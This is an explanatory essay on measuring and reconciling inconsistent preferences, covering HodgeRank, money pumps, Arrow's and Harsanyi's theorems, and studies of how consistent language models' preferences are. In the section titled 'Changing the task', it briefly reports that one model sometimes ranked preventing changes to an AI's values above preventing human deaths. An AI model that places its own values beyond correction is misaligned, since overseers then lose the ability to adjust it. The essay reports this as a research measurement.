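### Does utility depend on final wealth?

*Calibration Results for Non‐Expected Utility Theories* (Safra and Segal, 2008) shows that similar arguments apply to general alternatives to expected utility theory. This poses a problem for those who respond by giving up the theory but keeping the idea that people care about their final wealth.

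Another response applies expected utility to gains and losses instead of final wealth. Cox and Sadiraj argued in 2006 that this avoids Rabin's problem. Turning down the small toss at different levels of wealth then involves only the utilities of a $100 loss, a $110 gain and no change, so it implies nothing about the utility of larger sums. For example, someone who gives losses twice the weight of gains would turn down the small toss, because 2 × 100 is more than 110, but would accept a toss that loses them $1,000 or wins them $2,100.

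*Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory: A Calibration Exercise* (Schechter, 2006) uses experiments and income data from Paraguay to estimate risk aversion under two assumptions. If people had to consume their winnings immediately, their choices implied an average coefficient of relative risk aversion of about 1.9, which is unremarkable. If they could save and took the rest of their resources into account, the implied coefficients were in the thousands. Schechter interprets this as evidence that people bracket narrowly, judging the experimental bet apart from the rest of their finances.

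Applying utility to gains and losses rather than to final wealth can make choices between small and large bets consistent, but it no longer gives a single ranking of final outcomes. The same amount of wealth can be good or bad depending on where the person started and whether they count two results separately or together. A person who evaluates bets this way can also choose a dominated combination, like the one in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment, unless they have constant absolute risk aversion.

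But constant absolute risk aversion brings Rabin's problem back. Anyone with this kind of risk aversion who turns down the toss between losing $100 and winning $110 will also turn down every coin toss that could lose them more than about $760, however large the prize. Rabin cites an example by Hansson with even smaller stakes. If such a person is indifferent between a sure $7 and a coin toss for $21 or nothing, they prefer the $7 to any gamble with less than about a 38 percent chance of winning (Rabin rounds this to 40), however large the prize. So a narrow bracketer who turns down the $110 toss must either refuse some large bets that are enormously favourable or be willing, in some pair of decisions, to choose a combination that is certain to be worse than another.

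## How can the part that does not fit be measured?

Many of the conflicts in these experiments rule out a single utility function, but some are much larger than others. One person's comparisons may almost add up, while another's preferences form cycles. We can measure the difference by finding the ranking or utility function that comes closest to each person's preferences and calculating how much of them it fails to fit.

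### Fitting scores to comparisons

In *Statistical Ranking and Combinatorial Hodge Theory*, Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008) introduced a method, now known as HodgeRank, for combining ratings from many people, such as film reviews. It also works for one person's comparisons from several domains. Each comparison needs a strength, such as the amount the person would pay to swap one option for the other. We draw the options as points, draw a line between each pair the person has compared, and treat the strength of each preference as a flow along its line. If the person prefers a to b by 3, the flow is 3 in one direction and −3 in the other.

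If one cardinal utility function accounts for the strengths of a person's preferences, each strength is a difference between two utilities. The strength of preferring a to b plus the strength of preferring b to c must then equal the strength of preferring a to c. Suppose a person prefers a to b with a strength of 3, b to c with a strength of 2, and a to c with a strength of 2. The first two strengths sum to 5, but the third is 2, so no utility function fits all three comparisons.

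HodgeRank finds the scores that come closest. Write Xᵢⱼ for the strength of the preference for i over j, sᵢ for the score of i, and wᵢⱼ for the weight of the comparison, such as the number of times the person made it. The scores minimize the sum, over all compared pairs, of

wᵢⱼ (Xᵢⱼ − (sᵢ − sⱼ))².

If the person has compared every pair and the weights are equal, an option's score is the sum of its strengths against the others, divided by the number of options. So a scores (3 + 2)/3 = 5/3, b scores (−3 + 2)/3 = −1/3, and c scores (−2 − 2)/3 = −4/3.

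| Comparison | Strength | Difference in scores | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| a over b | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| b over c | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| a over c | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| Sum of squares | 17 | 14 | 3 |

A leftover of −1 for a over c is the same as 1 for c over a, so the leftover is a cycle from a to b to c and back to a, with a strength of 1 at each step. The leftover always consists of cycles, because if it favoured some option on balance, raising that option's score would improve the fit. The squares of the fitted values and the leftovers always sum to the squares of the original preferences, so 3/17 of the total, or 18 percent, is cyclic.

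This test is stricter than asking whether a ranking exists. The person in the example ranks the options consistently (a, b, c), but the strengths of their preferences conflict. If the data show which option the person chose but not how strongly they preferred it, an analyst might record every strength as 1. Then even a consistent ranking of three options has a cyclic part, because the strengths of a over b and b over c add up to 2, while the strength of a over c is recorded as 1.

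### Triangles and longer loops

In the example, the strengths around the triangle add up to 3 + 2 − 2 = 3. Jiang and colleagues call this sum the curl, after its counterpart for smooth rates of exchange. They split the leftover into a part made of cycles around triangles and a "harmonic" part, which runs around longer loops but adds up to zero around every triangle.

Suppose a person prefers a to b, b to c, c to d, and d to a, each with a strength of 1, and has never compared a with c or b with d. No three options have all been compared with one another, so there are no triangles in which a test could find an inconsistency. But each option wins one comparison and loses another by the same amount, so all four scores are zero and the residual is the entire sum of squares. Ignoring any one comparison would produce a ranking, but the top option would depend on which comparison was ignored.

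Asking the person for a missing comparison shows where the conflict lies. If they prefer a to c with a strength of x, the sum around a, b and c is 2 − x, and the sum around a, c and d is 2 + x. These add up to 4 whatever x is, so they can't both be zero, and at least one triangle is inconsistent. If x is 2, for instance, a, b and c are consistent and the conflict is among a, c and d.

The harmonic part disappears once triangles fill every loop of comparisons, as Xu, Xiong and colleagues (2017) explain in *HodgeRank with Information Maximization for Crowdsourced Pairwise Ranking Aggregation*. They propose choosing whichever new comparison most strengthens the connections in the network of options. In their experiments, this left fewer unfilled loops than choosing pairs at random. The choice doesn't depend on earlier answers, so a few odd ones at the start can't skew which pairs are compared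 next.

Jiang and colleagues suggest that when most of the leftover is in triangles, the scores are unreliable for closely ranked options but reliable for options far apart. For example, people might disagree about how to rank hamburgers, hot dogs and pizza, and how to rank caviar, foie gras and truffles, but agree that the second group is better. This may not hold when a triangle contains options that are far apart. If the person has compared every pair, the leftover is entirely in triangles, even when it comes from a conflict between many small steps and one large one, as in Tversky's gambles.

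### A compromise between exchange rates

HodgeRank can also fit exchange rates if we take logarithms, which turn the products along a chain of trades into sums. In the work–exercise–insurance example, a healthy day is worth $20 by the first two rates and $30 by the third, which is 1.5 times as much. With equal weights, least squares spreads this mismatch evenly, changing each of the three rates by a factor of 1.5^(1/3), or about 1.145. The value of an hour rises from $20 to $22.89, and a healthy day is worth $26.21.

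The cyclic share of the total means little here. If the prices were in cents, their logarithms would be larger and the share smaller, although the conflict would be the same. The factor of 1.5 doesn't depend on the units.

The compromise depends on the weights. If the insurance rate had ten times the weight of the others, perhaps because the person had made ten times as many choices about insurance, an hour would be worth $24.26 and a healthy day $29.43. Jiang and colleagues also consider minimizing the sum of the absolute errors, which makes the result less sensitive to a few extreme answers. With equal weights, the even compromise has the same total absolute error as putting the whole correction on one rate, such as valuing the hour at $30, so this method allows either.

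### Counting reversals, options and losses

One measure that doesn't need scores is the smallest number of comparisons we would have to reverse to get a ranking. niplav, a writer on the forum LessWrong, compares this approach with HodgeRank as a way to repair inconsistent preferences. HodgeRank only requires solving a set of linear equations, but finding the fewest reversals is NP-hard, so nobody knows a method that is fast in all cases. Many answers can also be equally good, as in the ring of four, where reversing any one comparison works.

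We can also count how many options we would have to set aside before the rest form a ranking. Suppose a person ranks ten films consistently, then compares each of them with an eleventh. They prefer the new film to each of the five best, but prefer each of the five worst to the new film. To get a ranking, we would have to reverse five preferences or set aside just the new film.

A third approach is to calculate how much a trader could extract with a money pump. Suppose the strengths in the first example are in dollars and the person starts with c. They pay $2 to swap it for b, pay $3 to swap b for a, and then accept $2 to go back to c. They have lost $3, which is the sum around the triangle. (Afriat's efficiency index similarly measures waste in choices from budgets.)

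The table compares the measures when every preference between films has a strength of $1. The last column lists the most a trader could gain in one trip around a loop.

| Example | Cyclic part of the sum of squares | Fewest reversals | Fewest options set aside | Trader's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle with strengths 3, 2 and 2 | 3 of 17 | 0 | 0 | $3 |
| Ring of four | 4 of 4 | 1 | 1 | $4 |
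| Eleven films | 33 of 55 | 5 | 1 | $11 |

The measures weight different things. Counting reversals treats slight and strong preferences alike. Counting options ignores how many comparisons each option appears in. The trader's gain depends on the stakes and on the most profitable loop, so one long loop can outweigh several short ones. HodgeRank squares the errors, so it gives most weight to large ones. For the films, part of HodgeRank's error comes from recording every strength as $1, since even a consistent ranking of eleven films would leave a squared error of 15 out of a total of 55.

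Minimizing squared errors can also change the order of options even when one ranking already fits every preference. Suppose a person prefers a to b by 1, b to c by 10, and a to c by 1. The ranking a, b, c agrees with all three preferences, but HodgeRank gives a a score of 2/3, b a score of 3 and c a score of −11/3, so b ranks first.

None of these measures shows which judgement is mistaken. Suppose a person prefers d to c, prefers c to both a and b, and prefers both a and b to d. Both of the resulting cycles contain the preference for d over c, so reversing that one preference removes them both. niplav uses this pattern to show that the method that reverses the fewest preferences can overturn one that was consistent on its own. But the person might be surest about the preference for d over c. It stands out only because the person has compared c and d with the same other options. Jiang and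 colleagues add that cycles need not be errors.

### Do language models have consistent preferences?

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, are convenient subjects for these measurements because a researcher can ask a model thousands of questions without its earlier answers affecting later ones. "Preference" here means only a tendency to choose one option over another, whether or not the model has experiences.

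Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They presented each pair in both orders and combined the answers. They then fitted a random utility model in which each outcome x has an average utility μₓ and a variance σₓ², and the probability of choosing x over y is

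Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z.

Larger models had fewer cycles, and a utility function predicted their choices more accurately. For the largest models, fewer than 1 percent of randomly chosen triples formed a cycle, compared with 25 percent for random preferences. Their preferences between lotteries also came closer to expected utility. This is good evidence that one ranking summarizes a large model's answers to one kind of question. But counting cycles doesn't test whether strengths of preference add up, and combining results from the two orders in which options are presented can hide position bias. A model that always picks Option A will choose each outcome half the time and appear indifferent between them.

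Some models do choose this way. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) offered a small model $20,000 in six months or at least $100,000 in ten years. With a deadline one to five years away, only the smaller sum could arrive in time, but the model still chose the larger one about half the time. Its choice depended mostly on the larger sum's position in the list of options. Of 30 models, only leading commercial ones chose correctly at least 95 percent of the time.

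*AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) had 20 models carry out the tasks they chose, whereas Mazeika and colleagues asked about imaginary outcomes. Each model picked one question from each of 900 pairs, mostly taken from Quora, and answered it. More capable models again had fewer cycles, with a correlation of −0.67 between capability and the probability of a cycle. Without the six models that had the strongest habits of choosing by position, the correlation was −0.60, but the rank correlation was no longer statistically significant. In a similar experiment with work tasks from different industries, removing such models left no clear trend.

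Wang and colleagues prefer the results for all 20 models, because a cycle is incoherent whether or not position causes it. That makes sense for someone who has to rely on the model's choices. But to find out whether the model has a stable ranking apart from the effect of position, we need to separate that effect from its preferences. Xu and colleagues' version of HodgeRank does this for pairs presented in both orders. If a beats b by 3 when a comes first, and b beats a by 1 when b comes first, the advantage of coming first is 2 and the preference for a over b is 1.

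The strength of a model's preferences can also change while their order stays the same. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), Buchanan and Foster had twelve models choose between investments described by their average return and risk. The models' choices were almost perfectly transitive, and they reliably rejected investments that were worse in both respects. But moving an investment to another place in the menu, or adding a clearly worse one, could change how strongly a model preferred one investment to another. The order changed only when two investments were nearly tied, so a count of cycles would miss most of this instability.

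### Prices and comparisons that disagree

Some software asks a language model to estimate what a user would pay for something, based on the user's description of their preferences. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, tested whether such estimates add up in dollars. They wrote three descriptions of a user's preferences for flights, three for apartments and three for hotels. They then put 300 questions to each of six models, asking each question 15 times.

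Some questions were about the most the user would pay for an item. Others were about how much the price of one of two offers would have to change to make them equally good. Suppose a model estimates that the user would pay at most $400 for flight A, on sale at $300, and at most $420 for flight B, on sale at $340. The user would gain $100 from A and $80 from B, so these estimates imply that B's price would have to fall by $20 to make the offers equally good. If the model's direct comparison of the offers gives $50, the two results differ by $30.

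Ford and colleagues also compared each direct answer with the sum of two smaller steps through an intermediate offer, which is the same test as adding up strengths around a triangle. The table shows how often the differences between methods were statistically significant, and the last column shows how often the item prices and the direct comparison clearly favoured different offers.

| Model | Direct answer and sum of steps disagree | Direct answer and item prices disagree | Item prices favour the other offer |
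|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 68.8% | 85.4% | 12.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 53.1% | 77.1% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.5% | 83.3% | 2.1% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 39.6% | 64.6% | 4.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 55.2% | 87.5% | 10.4% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 6.2% | 41.7% | 2.1% |

A statistically significant disagreement can still be small. To measure the size, Ford and colleagues gave each item the dollar value that best fitted all the answers about it. The typical remaining error ranged across models from 1.6 to 6.1 percent of the average listed price for flights and apartments, but from 18.9 to 44.9 percent for hotels. The hotel questions covered only three rooms at three prices each, so the larger hotel errors may come from the study's design rather than from anything about hotels. Qwen had the fewest significant disagreements but the largest error for hotels, probably because its answers varied more, which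 makes a disagreement harder to confirm.

The fit assumes that an item's value to the user doesn't depend on how much money they have left after paying. This is more plausible for a cheap flight than for rent. But even if the assumption is wrong, it is hard to see how that could explain a direct answer that disagrees with the sum of two steps, since those questions are all of the same kind. The results therefore show that a program can't treat a model's prices and comparisons as interchangeable. They don't show which answers are closer to what the user wants, because no human users took part. They also don't show that models are less consistent than people, who also price long shots above bets they prefer.

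### Changing the task

A change of wording can have a much larger effect. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, gave 82 models two descriptions of the same vote. Anyone who chooses A survives, while those who choose B die unless enough people choose B. The models chose B in 4.3 percent of trials when told that choosing A would keep them alive, and in 68.8 percent when told that everyone would survive if most people chose B. But the best choice depends on what others do, so a model that predicts more votes for B after reading the second description has a reason to choose B even if its preferences haven't changed.

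In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) asked five models to choose between the same options, both in a plain question and as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. In one experiment, the models compared 15 countries on traits such as culture and life expectancy. In another, they compared 50 outcomes, including lives saved, sums of money and changes to the model itself. The models made more than 1.2 million choices in total.

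The broad order of the 50 outcomes hardly changed between tasks, with an average rank correlation of 0.96. But 60.8 percent of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two tasks. Seven of the outcomes were preventing one death, each in a different world region. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, preventing changes to an AI's values ranked above six of these seven when the task was a school essay, above two when it was a video script, and above none in the other tasks.

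Ratios between utilities changed more. Trhlik and colleagues set the utility of "no change" to zero and divided the utility of one outcome by that of another. For the median pair of outcomes, the largest ratio across the five tasks was 2.47 times the smallest. Noise alone would make the largest of five estimates exceed the smallest, so the tasks probably don't account for all of the difference. In the country experiment, they directly compared the effect of changing the task with that of minor variations. For one model, changing the task significantly altered the choices in 37 percent of tests, compared with 10 percent for paraphrasing the question and 5 percent for changing how randomly the model picks its words.

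These findings are compatible with the low rate of cycles that Mazeika and colleagues found, because a model can have a nearly perfect ranking within each task and still rank some outcomes differently from one task to another. Mazeika and colleagues checked that their results survived translation, rewording and the addition of irrelevant text, but they didn't test a change of task. The findings limit what we can conclude from a single exchange rate. Mazeika and colleagues estimated that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Trhlik and colleagues didn't test that model and calculated their ratios differently, but their results suggest that such a figure could change considerably if the question were part of a news article.

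This counts as inconsistency if the task is only a frame for the choice, but not if it is part of what the model is choosing. A model that writes a video script for someone may be choosing what that person would plausibly say, much as a matchmaker ranks the same men differently for different women. Trhlik and colleagues didn't separate a change in the model's preferences from a change in its guess about what the user expects. Either change matters for predicting what the model will write, but only a change in preferences would be a conflict between the model's own rankings.

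## Can one person's conflicting preferences be aggregated like votes?

Measuring a conflict between a person's preferences doesn't show which ones should give way. We could treat each domain, criterion or motive as a voter with its own ranking, and use a voting rule to combine the rankings into one. Social choice theory studies such rules and shows when this can work.

### Three marriage partners

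May (1954), in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, argues that people who judge options by several criteria can easily have cyclic preferences. Moscati's *Early Experiments in Consumer Demand Theory* (2004) describes the experiment behind this argument. May asked 62 college students to choose between three hypothetical marriage partners, two at a time, and told them how the partners compared:

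| Criterion | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | x | y | z |
| Beauty | y | z | x |
| Wealth | z | x | y |

Partner x beats y on intelligence and wealth, y beats z on intelligence and beauty, and z beats x on beauty and wealth. Anyone who always picks the partner who is better on two of the three criteria therefore chooses x over y, y over z, and z over x. Voting theorists call this kind of cycle Condorcet's paradox. Seventeen students (27 percent) made these three choices.

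The students couldn't say they were indifferent, and some critics blamed the cycles on this. But indifferent students who guessed would produce cycles in both directions equally often. If all 17 cycles came from guesses, the chance that every one would run in the predicted direction is 1 in 131,072. Errors by students with stable rankings are also an unlikely explanation. If such students erred independently and equally often on each pair, each would have at most a 4/27 chance of producing the predicted cycle, so we would expect at most about nine such cycles, not 17.

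The students may instead have judged each pair by a single criterion, picked at random for each pair, rather than counting criteria. The chance of the predicted cycle would then be (2/3)³, or 30 percent, so about 18 of the 62 students would show it and only about two would show the opposite cycle. Asking the students to choose again several times could separate the two explanations, because someone who counts criteria gives the same answers every time.

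Moscati describes another early experiment, from 1957, in which the sociologist Arnold Rose asked 74 students which of two crimes was more serious, for every pair from a list of 13, and asked them again two months later. There were 341 cyclic patterns in the first round and 336 in the second, but more than 90 percent of those in the first round didn't recur. Rose attributed the ones that didn't recur to carelessness. Unlike May, he hadn't chosen the options to set criteria against one another.

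### Arrow's theorem within one person

Replacing majority rule with another voting rule doesn't solve the general problem, as Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951. Doyle and Wellman (1991), in *Impediments to Universal Preference-Based Default Theories*, apply his theorem to a single reasoner. They study software that draws tentative conclusions from rules of thumb, such as "Quakers are typically pacifists" and "Republicans are typically not pacifists". The rules conflict about Richard Nixon, who was both. Doyle and Wellman treat each rule as a preference between possible states of belief, and ask whether a general method could combine such preferences. For complete rankings, Arrow's conditions are:

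- **Unrestricted domain:** the method produces a complete and transitive ranking whatever the rankings it starts with.
- **Unanimity:** if one option is better than another on every criterion, it ranks higher overall.
- **Independence:** the overall order of two options depends only on how each criterion ranks those two.
- **No dictator:** no single criterion always gets its way.

If there are at least three options, no method satisfies all four.

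The proof is short when there are only two criteria. Suppose job a has better pay than job b but less leave, and the method ranks a at least as high as b. Now add a job c that pays less than both and has less leave than b but more than a. By independence, adding c can't change the order of a and b. Job b beats c on both criteria, so it ranks above c. Since a ranks at least as high as b, it also ranks above c, even though it beats c only on pay. By independence again, a must rank above c whenever it has better pay and less leave than c, whatever other jobs there are. Repeating the argument with other jobs extends this to every pair, which makes pay a dictator. If the method instead ranks b above a, leave is the dictator.

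### Which conditions are reasonable?

The first condition is easier to question for a person than for a society. Binder, in *Plural identities and preference formation*, mentions an objection that Susan Hurley raised in 1985. Arrow's theorem requires that the same options could be ranked in any order on each criterion. But when someone is choosing a partner, the candidates' ranking on intelligence depends on how intelligent they are, so a different ranking would require different candidates. Binder keeps the condition because a general procedure should work for different people, and Doyle and Wellman keep it because a reasoner may acquire new criteria, but neither reason applies to someone who only wants to settle one particular conflict.

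Majority rule also works for some restricted sets of rankings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* gives the example of three bears who share a pot of porridge. One likes it as hot as possible, another as cold as possible, and the third prefers warm, then hot, then cold. These preferences are single-peaked, meaning that the options lie on a line and each bear likes them less the farther they are from its favourite in either direction. With an odd number of such voters, majorities never form a cycle. A person's motives could fit this pattern when the options differ in one respect, such as working hours. May's partners can't fit it, because each of them is worst on one criterion, and the middle of three options on a line is never the worst when preferences are single-peaked.

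Independence rules out methods that use an option's position in each ranking, such as the Borda count. With four options, the Borda count gives four points for first place, three for second, two for third and one for last. Suppose one criterion ranks the options a, b, c, d and two others rank them b, a, c, d. Option b wins by 11 points to 10. If b drops to last place on the first criterion, a wins by 10 points to 9, although the order of a and b is the same as before on every criterion.

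Doyle and Wellman defend independence partly because methods that violate it reward voters for misstating their preferences. This matters less when one person combines criteria such as price and quality, because there are no separate voters to misstate anything. But dropping independence can make the result depend on which options are available. For example, the average-rank rule, a weighted Borda count, reversed a choice of beers when a decoy was added. Computing ranks from one fixed list of options would prevent such reversals, but the result would then depend on which options were on the list.

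A dictator is also less objectionable among one person's criteria than among voters. Someone might reasonably refuse to break a promise for any amount of money, and use money only to decide between options that keep it. Doyle and Wellman object that a fixed order of priority is rigid, because a lower criterion can never override a higher one, even if all the other criteria favor the same option as the lower one.

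Giving each motive authority over its own domain is more flexible, but can produce a cycle. Doyle and Wellman cite a 1970 theorem by Amartya Sen, which we can illustrate with two motives:

| Motive | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Career | demanding job, exercise | easy job, exercise | demanding job, rest |
| Health | easy job, exercise | demanding job, rest | demanding job, exercise |

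A person might choose on career grounds when two options differ only in the job, and on health grounds when they differ only in exercise. On career grounds, they prefer a demanding job with exercise to an easy job with exercise. On both grounds, they prefer the easy job with exercise to the demanding job with rest. But on health grounds, they prefer the demanding job with rest to the demanding job with exercise, so their preferences form a cycle.

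Preferences can form a cycle even when the parts don't disagree, as in a ring of domains. Binder considers parts that each compare only some of the options. One part may prefer a to b and c to d, while another prefers b to c and d to a. If neither part compares any other pair and the whole follows every unopposed preference, the result is a cycle of four options. Binder proves that this can't happen if, whenever some part prefers x to y and some part prefers y to z, at least one part prefers x to z. Separate domains often fail this condition because no part compares x with z.

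Another way around Arrow's theorem is to use more information than rankings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes median grading, in which each voter grades every option on a shared scale and the option with the highest median grade ranks first. Suppose each of May's partners is excellent on one criterion, good on another and poor on the third. All three have a median grade of "good", so the cycle becomes a tie, which a lottery could settle. But median grading assumes that "good" means the same for beauty as for wealth.

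### Harsanyi's weighted sum

Gambles provide even more information, because they show how strongly each part prefers one option to another. In 1955 John Harsanyi proved a theorem about combining several people's utilities that also applies to the parts of one person. Suppose each part ranks gambles by expected utility, and so does the whole. If the whole is also indifferent whenever every part is, its utility is a weighted sum of theirs, up to a constant:

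U = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ.

If the whole also favours any option that some part prefers and no part opposes, we can choose weights that are all positive.

To see why utilities add up, suppose a promotion is worth 1 to the career motive and 0 to the health motive, while a gym membership is worth 0 to the career motive and 1 to the health motive. A coin toss between the promotion and the membership gives each motive an expected utility of ½. So does a coin toss between getting both and getting neither. Both motives are indifferent between the two tosses, so the person as a whole must be too. If getting neither has utility 0 for the person, the utility of getting both must equal the utility of the promotion plus that of the membership.

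Harsanyi's theorem doesn't provide the weights. Suppose option A has a utility of 10 for career and 2 for health, and option B has 4 and 6. With equal weights, A wins by 12 to 10. If health has twice the weight, B wins by 16 to 14. Both sets of weights respect unanimity. The units of utility are also arbitrary, so if we doubled every career utility, we would have to halve career's weight to keep the same ranking. Doyle and Wellman note that measuring strength of preference within each criterion doesn't help unless we can also compare strengths across criteria.

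Such comparisons may be easier within a person than between people. One person can choose between a promotion and better health, and an analyst can use these choices to put the two on a common scale. No one can make the same kind of choice between two people's satisfactions, because no one experiences both. Following Harsanyi, some theorists ask people whether they would prefer one person's life, including that person's tastes, to another's. *Aggregating extended preferences* argues that this approach faces its own problem related to Arrow's theorem and recommends rules that violate independence.

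The advantage disappears if a person's own trade-offs conflict. In the work–exercise–insurance example, the person compares every pair of goods, but the resulting exchange rates are still inconsistent.

Harsanyi's unanimity condition is also questionable within a person. Suppose a balanced life has a utility of ½ for career and ½ for health. The alternative is a coin toss between a life with 1 for career and 0 for health and a life with 0 for career and 1 for health. Both options have an expected utility of ½ for each motive, so the condition requires the person to be indifferent between them. But someone might prefer the certainty of the balanced life. Multiplying the two utilities captures this preference, because the balanced life then scores ¼ and both of the others score 0. We have a reason to defer to the unanimous preferences of people, but it is less clear why a person should defer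 to their motives, which aren't people.

### When several rankings explain a choice

An observer could instead keep the rankings separate and explain each choice by one of them. In Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler's *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales* (2002), a set of rankings explains a person's choices if the option chosen from each menu is the best available according to at least one ranking. For example, a diner picks chicken over steak, but picks steak when frog's legs are also on the menu. Two rankings explain this if the diner ranks steak first at restaurants that serve frog's legs, perhaps because those have better cooks, and ranks chicken above steak elsewhere.

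With enough rankings, though, any pattern of choices can be explained. If there are N options, N rankings are enough when each has a different option at the top. Kalai and colleagues show that N − 1 are always enough. Let b be the person's choice from the full menu. Each other option gets a ranking that puts it first and b second. If the person chooses one of those options from a menu, its own ranking explains the choice. If they choose b from a smaller menu, at least one option is missing, and the ranking with that option at the top explains the choice.

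Two rankings can therefore explain any answers May's students might have given about three partners. May's evidence is better than an explanation fitted afterward because he chose the criteria in advance and they predicted the direction of the cycle.

Kalai and colleagues suggest judging an explanation by how few rankings it needs. As the number of options, N, grows, the share of possible choice patterns that can be explained with fewer than N − 1 rankings approaches zero, so explaining many choices with two or three rankings is informative. But this count can miss a simple explanation. Someone who always takes the second-largest slice of cake may just want a large slice without looking greedy, yet explaining those choices with rankings takes log₂ N of them, rounded up, or three for eight slices. A voter who always picks the median candidate from a left–right line of 10,000 would need more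 than 9,400 rankings, although a balance between two opposite aims explains the choices better.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that the appeal of the restaurant explanation also depends on a simple rule for when each ranking applies. *Rationalizing Choice with Multi-Self Models* studies models that combine several utility functions in each menu instead of picking one. Under an additional assumption about scale, these models generally need at most five utility functions for each "mistake", so choices with few mistakes can be explained with few utility functions.

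### Armstrong's partial preferences

Stuart Armstrong, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a way to turn a person's partial preferences into one utility function. A partial preference compares outcomes within one mental model, as in "the more people smile, the better". His method gives each partial preference its own utility function on a standard scale, then adds these functions, weighted by the strength of each preference.

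He found that this fails even when the preferences don't conflict. Suppose a person prefers A to B, B to C, A to C, B to D, and B to E, all with a weight of 1. Each comparison adds ½ to the preferred outcome and subtracts ½ from the other. The table shows the totals, along with the results of Armstrong's later method.

| Outcome | Adding utilities | Later method |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.67 |
| B | 1 | 0 |
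| C | −1 | −0.67 |
| D | −0.5 | −1 |
| E | −0.5 | −1 |

A and B have the same total utility, although the person prefers A to B. B ties with A only because it appears in more comparisons, and if the person also preferred B to some outcome F, B would rank above A. Adding utilities also counts some information twice. The preferences for A over B and B over C put A one unit above C. Including the direct preference for A over C widens the gap to two units, even though that preference already follows from the other two.

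Armstrong's later method treats each preference as a target for the gap between two utilities. For the five preferences above, it is the same calculation as HodgeRank. The gap between A and C is now 1.33, a compromise between the gap of 1 from the direct preference and the gap of 2 from adding the two steps through B.

When weights differ, each weight sets both the size of a target gap and how much an error in that gap counts. Armstrong thinks the two usually go together for people, so that they also care little about satisfying a slight preference. But someone can be completely sure of a slight preference, such as for $101 over $100. Like HodgeRank, the method can also overturn preferences that already fit a ranking.

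If no chain of comparisons connects two outcomes, ranking them requires a further assumption. Armstrong assumes that each connected group of outcomes has the same average utility. A reader of an earlier version objected that someone might have one preference between worlds where everyone's needs are met and another between worlds of extreme poverty. Under Armstrong's assumption, the two groups would be equally good on average. Armstrong replied that we should add the person's preference for worlds without poverty. This works if the person has such a preference and the analyst knows to ask about it.

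In that earlier version, the result also depended on how finely the person distinguished outcomes. A chain of four outcomes got utilities of −3, −1, 1 and 3, and a separate chain of three got −2, 0 and 2. Splitting the worst of the three into three nearly identical outcomes raised the utility of the best from 2 to 4, above the 3 given to the best outcome in the chain of four. Armstrong dealt with this by treating the tiny differences as a separate preference with a very low weight.

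Under Armstrong's programme, the person also has a say in how to resolve conflicts. An analyst can explain a contradiction and ask for a verdict, then check whether the answer changes with the wording or the order of the arguments. A stable answer is a good candidate for what the person wants, while a varying one means the preference is weak. Consistency does not automatically take priority, because a person's reasoned judgements override their other preferences only if the person gives their own reasoning enough weight. In Lichtenstein and Slovic's experiment, two students refused to give up their preference reversals. On Armstrong's approach, both their choices and their prices could still count as evidence of what they wanted, and the analyst would have to find a compromise between the two.

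## Is there good reason to be consistent across domains?

The best-known argument for calling Lichtenstein and Slovic's two unpersuaded students irrational is the money-pump argument, which says that a trader could use their answers to make a guaranteed profit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the idea to Frank Ramsey and a more detailed version to Donald Davidson and colleagues in 1955.

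### Pumping the three exchange rates

Suppose the person in the work–exercise–insurance example has a healthy day and meets a trader who adds a small bonus to each exchange:

| Trade | Domain | Why the person accepts | Cash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap the day for an hour and $1 | Exercise | The day is worth an hour | +$1 |
| Sell the hour for $21 | Work | The hour is worth $20 | +$21 |
| Buy the day back for $29 | Insurance | The day is worth $30 | −$29 |

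The person has the healthy day again but is $7 poorer. With smaller bonuses, the trader could take almost $10.

The argument assumes that the person can trade goods from one domain for goods from another, doesn't look ahead, and judges each trade alone. It also assumes that they would still pay something for a swap they favour, however much they have already lost, because otherwise the trader couldn't keep taking their money.

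The person can lose the same $7 through unrelated everyday choices, even though nobody buys and sells healthy days. Suppose they skip a workout, which saves an hour and a $1 locker fee but loses them a healthy day. They spend the hour on overtime for $21, then pay $29 for extra health cover that gains them a healthy day. They end up with the same free time and health as before but $7 less, although the gym, the employer and the insurer have nothing to do with one another.

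The philosopher Isaac Levi accepted arguments about choices made at one time, but thought that arguments from a series of choices over time were invalid. *Levi on Money Pumps and Diachronic Dutch-Book Arguments* (2006) disputes this. If the person had to accept or refuse all three trades together, they could add up the cash and see the loss. They would accept the package only by bracketing narrowly, like most of the people who chose Tversky and Kahneman's dominated pair of gambles.

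### A pump that survives foresight

A person who knows about all three trades in advance can also avoid the simple pump. They can predict that after selling the hour they would buy back the day, so selling the hour would leave them with the day and $7 less. They would rather keep the hour and the $1, so they accept the first trade, refuse the next and lose nothing.

Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, describes a pump that works on people who look ahead. In our example, the trader announces three offers to the owner of a healthy day. Accepting any of them ends the series, and refusing them all leaves the person with the day at no cost:

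1. Keep the day and pay $1.
2. Swap the day for $25.
3. Swap the day for an hour and $1.

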